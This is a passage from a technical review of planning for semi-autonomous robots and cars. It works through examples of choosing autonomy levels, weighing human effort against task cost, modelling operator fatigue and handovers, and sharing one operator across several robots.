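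With the original prices, supervision costs less than handing over control as long as q is below 0.9. The car initially estimates q at 0.5, so it starts with supervision wherever it may not act alone. If it learned about each kind of situation separately by counting responses, starting with one of each, the person would have to override it nine times in a row before it handed over control. In the model, those nine overrides cost only 9 more than nine handovers, though the person might find them much more annoying.

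If the person is perfectly consistent, q is either 0 or 1, and neither middle level is the best choice, just as supervision never was in the overtaking experiment. Basich and colleagues confirm in the appendix that a car with a perfect model of the person's feedback would never use verified or supervised autonomy here.

The calculation gives a different result for less consistent people. With a consistency of 0.8, the person objects with probability 0.9 where the rules call for it, so supervision and handing over both have a cost of exactly 10. With a consistency of 0.6, supervision has a cost of 9 and is better than handing over. The tie at 0.8 may be another reason the car learned slowly with that person, because a tiny error in its estimate changes which level looks better.

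Supervised driving does better when the person is inconsistent, because they sometimes forget to object. Every manoeuvre at an intersection succeeds in the simulation, so the car gets through and the missed objection is counted as a saving. At a real intersection, the lapse could cause a crash.

### When the least-cost level is forbidden

Acting alone has a cost of 0 in every row of the table, including the one where the person always objects. It can still be the best level when the calculation includes the cost of driving and the car is bad at the manoeuvre. If the car succeeds in overtaking one time in five on a single-lane road, and a failed attempt leaves it where it was, it needs five attempts on average, at a total cost of 5. Handing over has a cost of 11, even if the person succeeds on the first attempt.

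Only the autonomy profile κ therefore keeps the car from acting alone in these places, because acting alone has the lower cost. Letting the person override an unsupervised car, as the general 2022 rule does, would not change this. Even if the person overrode the car as often as under supervision, and with the same penalty, acting alone would cost 10q, which is never more than the 10 for handing over.

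This is a problem for the definition of competence as the least-cost level. Taken literally, the formula gives unsupervised autonomy as the car's competence at every intersection, including those where the person always objects. But Basich and colleagues write that where the person would object, the competence is no autonomy, and they report that the car reached the best level in every reachable state. The formula is consistent with these statements only if it is restricted to the levels the person would permit.

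With the restriction, saving time can never outweigh a refusal to let the car act alone. This helps when the person has noticed a danger that the car's model leaves out, such as black ice. But the costs alone no longer determine when the car should get help, since that also depends on how the person, or the program standing in for them, grants permission. For example, with the stricter threshold of 0.05 from the overtaking experiment, the person at 0.8 would keep the car under supervision at intersections where their own rules accept its driving, because they override it there 10% of the time.

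Another solution is to include the danger in the cost of acting alone. Handing over then costs less whenever the expected harm from acting alone is above 10. If a collision costs 10,000, the car should hand over when the chance of one is above one in a thousand. The original definition then works without a restriction, but the designer has to estimate the chance of a collision at each intersection, whereas a person can refuse permission without knowing it.

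### Adding up three kinds of cost

The calculations so far add the car's costs to the person's as though they had the same unit. In the general model, C̄ is a list of three costs, and the planner can combine them into a weighted sum:

$$\bar{C} = w_1 C + w_2\,\mu + w_3\,\rho$$

C is the cost of the task, μ is the system's cost of operating at a level of autonomy, and ρ is the human cost. Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all three doubles the cost of every policy. If w₁ is 1 and w₃ is 2, a minute of the person's effort adds as much cost as two minutes of driving.

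Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* why weighted sums are convenient. The weighted cost of a whole trip is the sum of the weighted costs of its steps, so the planner can treat the problem as having a single cost and use standard methods. This wouldn't work if, for example, the third takeover of a trip counted for more than the first two, because the best action could then depend on what had happened earlier in the trip.

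Once the weights differ, it matters which of the three costs a penalty belongs to. Basich and colleagues describe the penalty for an override as a cost to the system, although it represents the person finishing the manoeuvre. If the weight on human cost is w and the other weights are 1, handing over costs 10w and supervision costs w + 10q. At w = 2, with a person who always objects (q = 1), handing over costs 20 and supervision costs 12. A designer who doubled the weight to spare the person would get a car that waits for an override at every difficult intersection instead of handing over beforehand. Counting the penalty as a human cost avoids this.

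Weighted sums also have a limitation that no choice of weights can remove. Suppose a car can take one of three routes, with invented costs. The task cost includes the system's own cost of autonomy, and the last three columns give the weighted sum for three weights on human cost.

| Route | Task cost | Human cost | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.83 | Weight 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the centre | 30 | 20 | 40 | 46.7 | 55 |
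| Around the town | 45 | 2 | 46 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Partway around | 40 | 12 | 46 | 50 | 55 |

Going around the town takes 15 minutes longer than driving through the centre but saves the person 18 minutes of effort. Driving through the centre is therefore the best route when the weight on effort is below 15/18, or about 0.83, and going around is best above that.

The route partway around never has the lowest sum, whatever the weight. Its sum is lower than that of the way around only if the weight is below 0.5, and lower than that of the centre only if the weight is above 1.25. But somebody could have good reasons to prefer it, for example a dispatcher who has 40 minutes for the delivery and an assistant who is free for only 15 minutes.

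Roijers and colleagues describe a similar case. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, even though a weighted sum may never rank it first.

The three routes also show how sensitive a plan can be to the weight. Raising the weight from 0.82 to 0.84 cuts the human cost of the trip from 20 to 2. These weights correspond to valuing a minute of an assistant's time at 49 and 50 seconds of driving, so a designer who can't say which value is right has no basis for choosing between the two plans.

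Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. They recommend that, when weights are hard to specify, the planner produce a set of good policies and let the user pick one. A dispatcher who sees all three routes can choose the third without stating a weight. This is easy with three routes, but a competence-aware system chooses a level of autonomy for every action in every state, so there could be a very large number of policies worth showing.

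### Capping the person's effort

The designer can also limit the person's effort instead of putting a price on it. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest task cost within that limit. A limit of 12 on human cost rules out the route through the centre, and the route partway around is the faster of the two that remain.

A random choice between the other two routes does better, however. Suppose the car drives through the centre with probability 5/9 and around the town with probability 4/9:

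- Expected human cost: 5/9 × 20 + 4/9 × 2 = 12
- Expected task cost: 5/9 × 30 + 4/9 × 45 = 36.7

The random plan has the same expected human cost as the route partway around and takes 3.3 minutes less on average. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, describe this as a general feature of SSPs with a cap on a secondary cost. A policy that exceeds the cap can be mixed with others so that the average stays within it, so in some problems every optimal policy is random. An ordinary SSP that has a solution always has at least one optimal policy that is not random.

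Schmalz and Trevizan's algorithm, CARL, solves capped problems by way of weighted sums. For each weight λ on human cost, it finds the policy with the lowest weighted sum and then subtracts λ times the cap. It searches for the weight that makes the result as large as possible. For the three routes and a cap of 12, the result is

$$L(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 30 + 20\lambda - 12\lambda = 30 + 8\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \le 0.83\\ 45 + 2\lambda - 12\lambda = 45 - 10\lambda & \text{if } \lambda \ge 0.83 \end{cases}$$

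L rises until λ reaches 0.83 and then falls. Its maximum, 36.7, equals the expected task cost of the random plan. At this weight, the routes through the centre and around it are equally good, and the algorithm mixes them so that the human cost is 12. Someone who sets the limit at 12 minutes therefore implicitly values a minute of the person's effort at 0.83 minutes of driving.

CARL is also fast because each weighted sum is an ordinary SSP, which it can solve with efficient methods. It solved 1,264 of 1,290 test problems, while the best earlier methods solved 808.

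Whether a random plan is acceptable depends on what the cap is for. If an assistant helps with many trips and has an average of 12 minutes for each, the mixture fits. The car could also drive through the centre on five of every nine trips on a fixed schedule instead of choosing at random. But if the assistant has to leave after 12 minutes, the mixture breaks the limit on more than half the trips. The cap then has to apply to each trip separately, and the car should take the route partway around.

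Random plans can also be unacceptable in themselves. Roijers and colleagues note that it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's medical treatment by tossing a coin. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (2022) considers only non-random policies, on the grounds that they are easier to explain and more reliable in safety-critical work such as aircraft operations. This restriction makes the planning problem considerably harder to solve.

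### Ranking the objectives

A third approach is to rank the objectives. The planner first finds the policies that are best for the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. The car drives through the centre if driving time comes first and around the town if the person's effort does. Ranking adds little here, because a weight far enough above or below 0.83 gives the same two routes. It also allows no compromise, so with effort ranked first, the car would drive an extra hour to save the person one minute.

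Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, make rankings more flexible by adding slack, the amount by which the planner may fall short of the best value for one objective to do better on the next. If driving time comes first with a slack of 10 minutes, the car may take up to 40 minutes. This allows the route through the centre and the route partway around, and the latter needs less help. If the person's effort comes first with the same slack, the human cost may be as high as 12. This allows the way around and the route partway around, and the latter is faster. Both rankings therefore select the route partway around, which no weighted sum can select.

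The planner in Wray and colleagues' model discounts the future by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at every step. To guarantee that the total loss stays within a slack of δ, it allows each decision to lose at most (1 − γ)δ. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 10 minutes, that is 0.1 minutes per decision. If the three routes separate at one intersection, choosing the middle route uses all 10 minutes at once, so the planner rejects it even though the total loss is within the slack. An SSP does not discount, so γ = 1 and the formula allows no slack. Wray and colleagues mention that a designer can relax the limit in practice, but the plan may then lose more than the stated slack.

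They tested the method on road maps of ten American cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. The planner ranked travel time first, with a slack of 10 seconds, but put the driver's fatigue first whenever the driver was tired. In their Boston example, the car took a more direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer route with more automated driving when the driver was tired. On an ordinary processor, planning took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as it did with a weighted sum of the objectives.

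Wray and colleagues also proved that some ranked problems have solutions that no weighted sum can single out. Their counterexample has four states and two objectives, whose order differs between states. The ranked solution requires a weight of exactly 1/3 on the first objective in two of the states and exactly 2/3 in the other two, so no single set of weights works for all four. A driver whose priorities change during the trip can create the same difficulty, since the designer would need one exchange rate for the whole plan.

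Basich and colleagues write that competence-aware systems could be extended to ranked or capped objectives, but that the properties they proved for weighted sums might no longer hold.

A cap on average effort would affect the definition of competence. At an intersection where the car may not act alone, the best plan might use supervision on some trips and hand over control on others, in fixed proportions. The car would then have no single best level there, so the percentage of states in which it uses the best level would need a new definition.

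## Operators who differ and whose condition changes

In the Amherst experiment, a handover has a cost of 10 whether it is the first of the trip or the fifth, and the person completes the manoeuvre every time. Real operators get tired and distracted, and some are better at a job than others. A planner that ignores this may call on someone who is too tired or distracted to help, or tire a rested operator with easy work.

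### An operator who gets worse with every takeover

Suppose a robot has to get through four doors in a row and makes one attempt at each. If an attempt fails, someone comes to resolve the problem and the robot moves on. Working alone, the robot fails at 20% of doors. A remote operator can take over at any door. The operator fails 5% of the time on the first takeover, and each takeover adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate of the next.

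| Doors the operator takes | Operator's expected failures | Robot's expected failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The best plan is to hand over to the operator at two doors. A competence-aware system can't represent the reason, because its human transition function τ depends only on the state and the action. If the robot learned from runs in which the operator took all four doors, and it treated the doors as alike, it would estimate the operator's failure rate at 20%, the same as its own, and calling the operator would seem to make no difference. If it estimated each door separately, it would learn a rate of 35% for the fourth, although a fresh operator would fail there only 5% of the time.

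Letting τ depend on the last level as well would not be enough. When the robot reaches the fourth door after acting alone at the third, the operator may have taken over zero, one or two times, so the failure rate may be 5%, 15% or 25%. The model represents all three cases with the single state ⟨fourth door, l₃⟩. Adding the number of takeovers to the state would distinguish them, but the model would have up to four times as many states.

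Because the state includes the count, the planner can also save the operator for later doors. Suppose the robot fails 18% of the time at each of the first two doors and 30% at each of the last two. A fresh operator would do much better than the robot at the first door, but the best plan is to call the operator only at the last two, which gives 0.56 expected failures. Calling at the first two instead gives 0.80.

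Basich and colleagues suggest that a model of the human's state would represent fatigue better than the last level of autonomy does. The simplest such model is a count of takeovers, but it works only if all operators tire at the same known rate and start the day fresh. Otherwise the robot has to estimate the operator's fatigue, which it cannot observe.

### A handover that takes time and can fail

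*Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) presents an early model of shared control in which the operator's attention level is either 0 or 1. The operator can take over only in certain mental states, for example when aware of what the system is doing and not busy with another task.

A car can also try to get a busy driver's attention. For this, Wray and colleagues connected two planning models, one for the route and one for the handover. The route planner solves an SSP whose state is the intersection the car has reached and whether the driver or the car is in control. It chooses which road to take and who should be in control next. The cost of each road is the time it takes to drive it at the speed limit.

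Let c be whoever is in control now and T_c the transition probabilities when c drives. The probability of reaching state s′ with c′ in control is

$$
T_+ =
\begin{cases}
T_c(s,a,s') & \text{if the plan is to keep } c \text{, and } c'=c\\
T_c(s,a,s')\,h(c') & \text{if the plan is to switch}\\
0 & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

h(c′) is the probability that c′ has control at the end of the handover. Whoever is driving keeps driving during the handover, and if it fails, c′ = c. The last line rules out unplanned changes of control, so the driver in this model cannot override the car.

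The second model, which supplies h, is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Markov decision processes (MDPs) are the general class of planning problems that includes SSPs. In a POMDP, the planner cannot see the full state, so it keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, and updates it with each observation. In the handover model, Wray and colleagues include in the state the time remaining, the last message to the driver and the driver's hidden condition. The car monitors the driver with noisy sensors, and at each moment it chooses a message or aborts the handover. Wray and colleagues count the human's effort as annoyance that builds up with the messages, which discourages sending the most insistent one first.

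An invented case shows how the two models work together. A car is approaching a road it can't drive and has time to send three messages. After each message, an attentive driver takes the wheel with probability 0.6 and a distracted driver with probability 0.2. All three messages fail with probability 0.4³ = 0.064 if the driver is attentive and 0.8³ = 0.512 if the driver is distracted. If drivers are distracted half the time, the handover fails 29% of the time. When it fails, the car pulls over and loses 15 minutes, so the expected delay is 4.3 minutes. The route planner should choose a detour that the car can drive if it adds less than 4.3 minutes. If the car starts early enough to send six messages, the failure rate falls to 13% and the expected delay to 2 minutes, and most detours are no longer worthwhile.

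If the driver is certainly distracted, a detour of up to 7.7 minutes would be worthwhile. But the route planner's state doesn't include the driver's condition, so the planner can only use the overall rate. To plan for this driver, a designer would have to add the condition to that state too.

Wray and colleagues tested the combined model on OpenStreetMap road data from ten cities and found that collaboration between car and driver helped. Road data can show how often a route needs a handover, but not whether real drivers respond to messages as the handover model predicts.

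The model also assumes that the driver can drive on every road. The driver's condition has no effect after the handover, so a prompt handover to a tired driver counts as a complete success. This may be a reasonable simplification on roads where the car can't drive itself, since the tired driver is the only one available there. It is a poor simplification on roads where either could drive and the aim is to choose the better driver.

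### Several operators, each in a changing condition

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) extends the competence-aware system to several operators who differ and whose condition changes at random. In this contextual competence-aware system (CoCAS), the best level of autonomy for an action can depend on the context as well as on the robot's surroundings.

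Suppose the two people at the laboratory door work alternate shifts, and one objects three times in ten while the other objects six times in ten. The base model has only one feedback profile, so the robot would estimate that the person at the door objects 45 times in 100. Supervision would then appear to take 4.02 minutes and calling the person to open the door 4.0 minutes, so the robot would call whoever is there every time. A robot whose model includes who is on duty would use supervision with the person who objects less, which takes 3.4 minutes, and call the other, which takes 4.0, for an average of 3.7 minutes.

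The two people could also be one person at the start and end of a shift. If the model includes the probability that a fresh operator becomes tired, the planner can plan for that change. A robot with one difficult door and several easy ones on its round might start with the difficult one, while the operator is likely to be fresh. The human cost ρ can also be higher for a tired operator than for a fresh one, whereas the base model has to use the same value for both.

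In *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, Basich reports that the theoretical guarantees of the base model carry over and that the contextual model can represent strictly more. It covers every competence-aware system as the special case with one operator whose condition never changes. It also covers cases like the laboratory door, where two people can have different response rates in the same state. A single feedback profile can't represent both people unless the designer adds the operator to the state.

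The base model's proof that the robot eventually uses the best level everywhere assumes that the person's responses come from one fixed distribution. Including operator conditions in the model makes this guarantee more useful, because a tired person can respond differently from a fresh one without breaking the assumption, as long as each condition has its own fixed distribution. But the guarantee still applies only in the long run, and the robot takes longer to learn the best levels. If it learned separately about five operators with two conditions each, and needed ten responses at a door to choose the right level in each of these ten contexts, it would need a hundred responses at every door instead of ten.

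The robot also has to attribute each response to the right context. A rota shows who is on duty but not how tired they are.

### Inferring fatigue from the results

In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models* (2022), Costen, Rigter and colleagues have the planner infer an operator's condition from how well the operator's work turns out. The visible part of the state describes the surroundings and the progress of the task. The hidden part is each operator's condition, such as "alert" or "tired", or "skilled" or "unskilled". POMDPs with this split are called mixed-observability MDPs, and they are easier to solve than POMDPs in which the whole state may be hidden.

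At each step, the planner decides only which operator takes control, a human or an automatic controller. It cannot choose supervision or request approval. For each condition an operator can be in, the planner has a model of how the operator performs, built from earlier data. It also has two models of how the condition changes, one for when the operator is in control and one for when they are not, so an operator can tire while working and recover while resting.

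In the main experiment, a drone has to take a good photo at each of four waypoints. A photo is good with probability 0.9 if an alert human is in control, 0.3 if a tired human is, and 0.6 if the automatic controller is. Taking another photo at the same waypoint uses 20 units of petrol and flying to another point uses 60. The human starts alert, and after each task the probability of becoming tired is

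$$P(\text{tired} \mid \text{alert}) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

In the formula Costen and colleagues use, a person has a 50% chance of being tired after n tasks, although they describe n as the average number of tasks before the person gets tired. For n = 7, the probability of getting tired is 0.094 per task, so the average is 10.6 tasks. In this experiment, a tired person never recovers.

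A planner that considered only the next photo would choose the human whenever the probability b of tiredness was below one half, because the human's chance of a good photo, 0.9 − 0.6b, would then exceed the automatic controller's 0.6. When n = 7, b is 0.09 after the first photo, whether that photo is good or bad, because the human is certainly alert when taking it. If the second photo is good, Bayes' rule and the chance of tiring during the task put b at 0.12. If it is bad, b rises to 0.48, because a tired person takes a bad photo seven times as often as an alert one. The human is still slightly the better choice. After another bad photo, b is 0.88 and the automatic controller should take over. The human then takes no more photos, so the planner gets no new evidence about tiredness and has no new reason to hand control back.

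Costen and colleagues compared this belief-based planner with two others over 2,000 simulated flights. One assumed, as in earlier work by Feng and colleagues, that the human gets tired after a fixed number of tasks. The other used the correct random model of fatigue but ignored the photos, drawing the human's condition at random from the model after each task. The belief-based planner used the least petrol, but when the planners had the right value of n, all three averaged between about 520 and 545 units, a difference of little more than the petrol used for one extra photo.

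The difference was larger when the model was wrong. When n was set to 7 for a person who tired sooner, the fixed-count planner kept a tired human in control and used much more petrol. A tired human needs 3.3 photos per waypoint on average and the automatic controller 1.7, so each such waypoint wastes about 33 units. The belief-based planner switched to the automatic controller after bad photos. This result supports the method better than the first comparison does, because nobody will know n exactly for a new operator. The planner that did not use the photos did so poorly that Costen and colleagues dropped it from the later tests, which suggests that a random model of fatigue is of little use unless the planner also updates it from results.

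The second test used the computer game Angry Birds, in which a player has five birds to shoot at six pigs. Two programs, one good and one bad, stood in for a human whose skill was unknown but fixed during each game. Before each shot, the planner chose whether the "human" or a third program should take it. The belief-based planner hit more pigs than a planner with a single averaged model of the human when the chance of a skilled player was 25%, 50% or 75%. At 0% and 100%, where the human's skill was certain, the two did about equally well. Starting with the wrong estimate of that chance did not significantly affect the belief-based planner's results.

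The drone's planner accounts for petrol but not for the human's effort. The reward in the general model also depends only on changes in the surroundings, so using the operator's time carries no penalty unless it tires the operator. Such a planner would keep an alert person at the controls all day for a small gain in photo quality. Adding a penalty for each step of human control would be simple, but would again raise the question of how large it should be.

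Costen and colleagues criticise the 2020 competence-aware system for assuming that the human driver is perfect. The criticism is fair for the driving experiments, where the person always completes the manoeuvre, but not for the model, where τ can include any probability that the person fails. However, τ cannot change as the person tires.

Learning from results avoids the need for cameras or other sensors near the operator, but it requires failures that are frequent and minor enough to tolerate, such as bad photos. Suppose instead that an alert driver crashes on one trip in 10,000 and a tired driver on one in 1,000. A hundred safe trips in a row would lower the odds that the driver is tired by only 9%, and the first clear evidence would be a crash. For driving, sensors that monitor the driver before the handover, as in Wray and colleagues' model, are more promising.

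### One operator for several robots

When several robots share an operator, helping one means not helping the others. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues (2024) plan for a team of robots and one human. The state describes the situation of every robot, and the plan sets what each robot does and which of them, if any, the human helps. One or more hidden numbers θ between 0 and 1 describe the human's ability. The chance that the human succeeds at a task depends on θ, for example as 0.4 + 0.3θ.

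Solving this as one problem quickly becomes impractical because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Costen and colleagues use bidding instead. At each step, every robot computes how much the human's help would improve its expected performance compared with acting alone, and bids that amount. The human helps the robot with the highest positive bid, the other robots continue alone, and all of them receive the updated belief about θ.

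A robot that bids only for its own benefit undervalues what the others could learn. In one experiment, the first robot had mostly low-value tasks at which the human succeeded with probability 0.1 + 0.9θ, and the second had a few high-value tasks with probability 0.05 + 0.8θ. If every value of θ is equally likely at first, the second robot should expect the human to succeed at its tasks 45% of the time. This estimate rises to 56% after the human succeeds at one of the first robot's tasks and falls to 32% after a failure. If the second robot succeeds half the time alone, one low-stakes trial on the first robot's task is enough to decide whether the second should ask for help.

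Costen and colleagues therefore add a bonus for information to each robot's reward:

$$R_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,R + \alpha \times (\text{expected fall in the variance of } \theta)$$

The robots learn too little about the human when α is near 0 and give too little weight to their tasks when it is near 1. With two robots and ten tasks each, bidding did as well as solving the joint problem when α was between 0.4 and 0.6. Bidding took 2 minutes per decision, compared with 10.5 for the joint problem. With three robots, the joint problem took about 193 minutes.

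In the main experiment, four robots each followed a path of eight segments. Each attempt at a segment carried a penalty of 2. A failure added 4 and left the robot stuck until the human came, and each use of the human added 0.75. Bidding gave an average reward of −132.07, compared with −200.44 for an earlier method by Dahiya and colleagues, so the total penalty was about a third lower. The earlier method requires the human's success rates in advance and assumes that the human always does better than the robot. Here the rates were random and unknown, so the comparison measures how much reward is lost by relying on those assumptions when they are false.

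On a five-by-five grid with two to eight robots, bidding did better than the other method at every team size. With both methods, the average result per robot got worse as the team grew, because each robot got less of the human's time.

Human intervention has a low cost in this experiment: 0.75, less than half the cost of the robot's own attempt. In the Amherst experiment, a handover cost ten times as much as a step on the road. A higher cost would lead to fewer requests and slower learning about the human, and might shrink the advantage. Each robot also plans as though the human were always available. Costen and colleagues limit the resulting error by having the robots plan only a short way ahead, but a robot may still enter a difficult segment expecting help that goes to another robot.

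Costen and colleagues assume that the human's ability stays fixed during a run and leave changing performance to future work. The shared operator in their model therefore never tires, although someone who helps eight robots in turn is more likely to tire than someone who helps one.

### When the robot is unsure of its own state

A natural next step would be to give competence-aware systems hidden states as well, so they could choose a level of autonomy while estimating the operator's condition or an obstacle that is hard to see. Basich and colleagues identify two difficulties with this.

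The first is that the robot can no longer identify which state a response belongs to. Suppose the person refuses requests at 10% of light doors and 90% of heavy ones, and the robot, in a dim room, estimates a 70% chance that a door is light. If the person refuses, the probability that the door is heavy becomes 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. A robot that recorded the refusal under "light door", the likelier option beforehand, would therefore be wrong about four times in five. But calculating the 79% requires the two refusal rates, which the robot has yet to learn. It could estimate the rates and the kind of door together, but the base model's proof would no longer apply because it relies on counting responses in known states.

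The second obstacle is the definition of competence, which is the best level for an action in a given state. Suppose the levels have these expected costs:

| Level | Light door | Heavy door | Either, equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Verified | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| No autonomy | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The robot's competence is unsupervised autonomy at a light door and no autonomy at a heavy one. If it can't tell which door it is facing, its best choice is to ask for approval. That is not the best level for either door, so the robot is never level-optimal when judged by the actual door.

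Permissions have a similar problem. If the person allows the robot to open light doors alone, it is unclear whether the robot may also open a door alone when there is a 95% probability that the door is light.

Basich and colleagues suggest defining competence over observations instead of states. The robot would then have a competence for doors that look light, and it could record each response under what it saw, which it always knows. But the meaning of an observation can change. If somebody installs a better lamp, fewer of the doors that look light will be heavy, and the robot's records will be out of date even though the person's rules are the same. In *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, Basich shows how to extend the model to partially observable settings in a well-defined way.

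The drone planner avoids both obstacles because its problem is simpler. It fully observes its surroundings and has no approvals or refusals to attribute. It also starts with a model of how the operator performs in each condition, so it only has to infer which condition the operator is in. A competence-aware system would face a much harder problem if it had to learn how a tired person responds and also infer when that person was tired.

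Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy*, include the operator's condition in the observable state. Alongside the task, their planner tracks an "interaction context": who has the initiative, how the other side may respond, and whether work is going normally or has moved into recovery. If the human's engagement is declining, the robot may wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, and the planner accounts for how each choice affects later engagement. Because these choices are part of the plan, the framework needs no list of autonomy levels. They proved that the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, so value iteration can solve it without beliefs about hidden states. This requires engagement to be measurable. They leave the experiments to a longer version of this short paper.

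## Planning without a fixed list of levels

A competence-aware system chooses from a list of levels that its designer wrote beforehand. Shekhar and colleagues argue against planning with such lists in their conceptual framework. They point out that real systems don't operate at a single level, and that how well human help works depends on when the person steps in and how engaged they are. A label such as "verified autonomy" leaves out both. Designers who start from separate modes have to add rules outside the planner, such as an alarm that sounds after ten seconds without an answer, and the planner cannot weigh that alarm against other ways of getting one.

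Shekhar and colleagues instead make the interaction context (initiative, responsiveness, and normal work or recovery) part of the state. Suppose interrupting an operator about an easy door makes them slower to respond at a difficult door later. If the state includes the operator's responsiveness, the planner can account for that delay when deciding whether to interrupt them about the easy door.

### A snowy bridge

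In one example, a robot comes to a snow-covered bridge. A human has to drive it across by remote control, even if this is inefficient according to the robot's model.

A fixed list of levels can handle a snowy bridge. In a competence-aware system, κ could permit only the no-autonomy level there, or the domain model could give the robot a low probability of crossing alone. The case is harder if the operator is also distracted, because the basic model hands over control without considering whether the person is ready.

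Jeanpierre and Mouaddib had worked on a related problem with Loïs Vanhée in *Optimizing Requests for Support in Context-Restricted Autonomy* (2021). As Shekhar and colleagues describe it, that model is an MDP in which the context restricts what the robot may do alone, support is available only with some probability, and the planner computes when to request it. The model represents authorisation, denial and override as state-dependent transition probabilities. Shekhar and colleagues object that the plan ignores how the robot's behaviour affects the person's engagement, so it does not account for the person responding worse after repeated interruptions.

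Other researchers had already modelled such effects. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* models the operator's attention as a separate MDP. Events move the operator from one mental state to another, and each change has a cost in human effort.

### From a proposal to an action

In October 2026, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, supplied the proofs and experiments that their short abstract had left out. In this version, the planner chooses a joint action, which pairs something the robot does with something the human does. For example, the robot requests authorisation to cross a bridge and the human evaluates the request. A function then looks up the joint action and the context and returns one of a short list of outcomes:

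| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The human carries out the action |
| Full autonomy | The robot carries out the action |
| Advice | The robot suggests an action, and the human either does it or does something else |
| Authorisation | The robot carries out the action if the human accepts it; otherwise the human takes over |
| Recovery | The interaction has failed, for example because attention is low, and a fallback policy takes over |

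Under authorisation, if the human rejects the robot's request, the robot hands over control and the human decides what to do. This avoids the repeated requests that the rule for verified autonomy allows.

But planning again relies on a list of levels, because the context is now a pair, a level of autonomy and a level of attention, each from a finite list. The function can also mark a joint action as invalid in some context, much as κ excludes a level. Unlike κ, it depends only on the joint action and the context, so it cannot take the robot's surroundings into account. To keep the robot from crossing a snowy bridge alone, the designer has to make the level of autonomy drop as the robot reaches the bridge.

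The proof that Shekhar and colleagues give for the reduction to an ordinary MDP is short. The context is part of the state, so the state and the joint action together determine a single outcome σ. That outcome fixes the transition probabilities T, the reward R and the discount γ, and nothing that happened earlier matters. The value of a state is then

$$V(s)=\max_{a\ \text{valid in}\ s}\;\sum_{s'}T_\sigma(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R_\sigma(s,a,s')+\gamma_\sigma(s,a,s')\,V(s')\bigr]$$

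This is the usual equation for an MDP with rewards in place of costs.

A second bridge example shows what advice can add. Each of three bridges gives an immediate reward and a likely later payoff. The human applies a discount factor of 0.2 to the later payoff and the robot applies 0.99, so the human is much more short-sighted.

| Bridge | Immediate reward (human crosses) | Immediate reward (robot crosses) | Later payoff | Value to the human | Value to the robot |
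|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 10, with probability 0.8 | 16.6 | 22.9 |
| 2 | −15 | −40 | 150, with probability 0.99 | 14.7 | 107 |
| 3 | −15 | 20 | 112, with probability 0.9 | 5.2 | 120 |

Acting alone, the human takes the first bridge and the robot takes the third. The best result, worth 132 with the robot's discount factor, comes from the human driving across the second bridge. The robot can achieve this only by suggesting it. If the human rejects the suggestion and takes the first bridge, Shekhar and colleagues value the result at 16.6. Advice therefore beats full autonomy when the human accepts with probability at least 0.90. They assume that an attentive human accepts 95% of the time and an inattentive one 20%, so the robot should advise an attentive human and act alone when the human is inattentive.

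The comparison uses the robot's discount factor for 132 and the human's for 16.6. Using the robot's factor throughout makes little difference here, giving a threshold of 0.89. But the human values the second bridge less than the first, so the case for advice depends on the robot being right about the future.

Shekhar and colleagues also tested the model on a simulated 8-by-9 grid with three bridges. Above the second bridge, the best advice was to turn left when the human's attention was low and to cross when it was high. At medium attention, the two suggestions were almost equally good (7.09 and 7.06), even though the simulated human would have agreed to cross 70% of the time. This is because the calculation also accounts for an inattentive human driving worse.

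In every reported result, the interaction is limited to advice, so the planner never has to choose between advising, asking for authorisation and acting alone. A formula stands in for the human, and the planner is not compared with one that uses levels. The abstract promised behaviour beyond the scope of existing models. In the longer paper, Shekhar and colleagues claim more modestly that their framework organises a model better but cannot express anything a well-structured MDP could not. They leave measuring that advantage to future work.

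They also group the 2020 competence-aware system with approaches that treat control as an externally selected mode and assume that the human is available. The basic model does assume an available human, but its policy chooses the level of autonomy at every step, so the mode isn't selected externally.

### A robot team that changes levels by rule

Another design keeps the list of levels but leaves the choice between them to simple rules. Oberacker, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, describe software that lets one operator supervise a team of exploration robots from a control station. It has three levels:

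- **Mission level:** the robots choose their own objectives from a shared list, such as a rock to measure.
- **Task level:** each robot carries out its objective alone, but the operator can send it to a position or disable some of its actions.
- **Driver level:** the operator steers the robot directly.

The robots work at the highest level of autonomy they can, but the operator can step in at any time. A robot's control program picks a new objective only if nobody is steering the robot. A robot also suspends its own mission-level autonomy when it reaches a measurement site. It sends a picture to the control station and waits for people to choose the exact spot.

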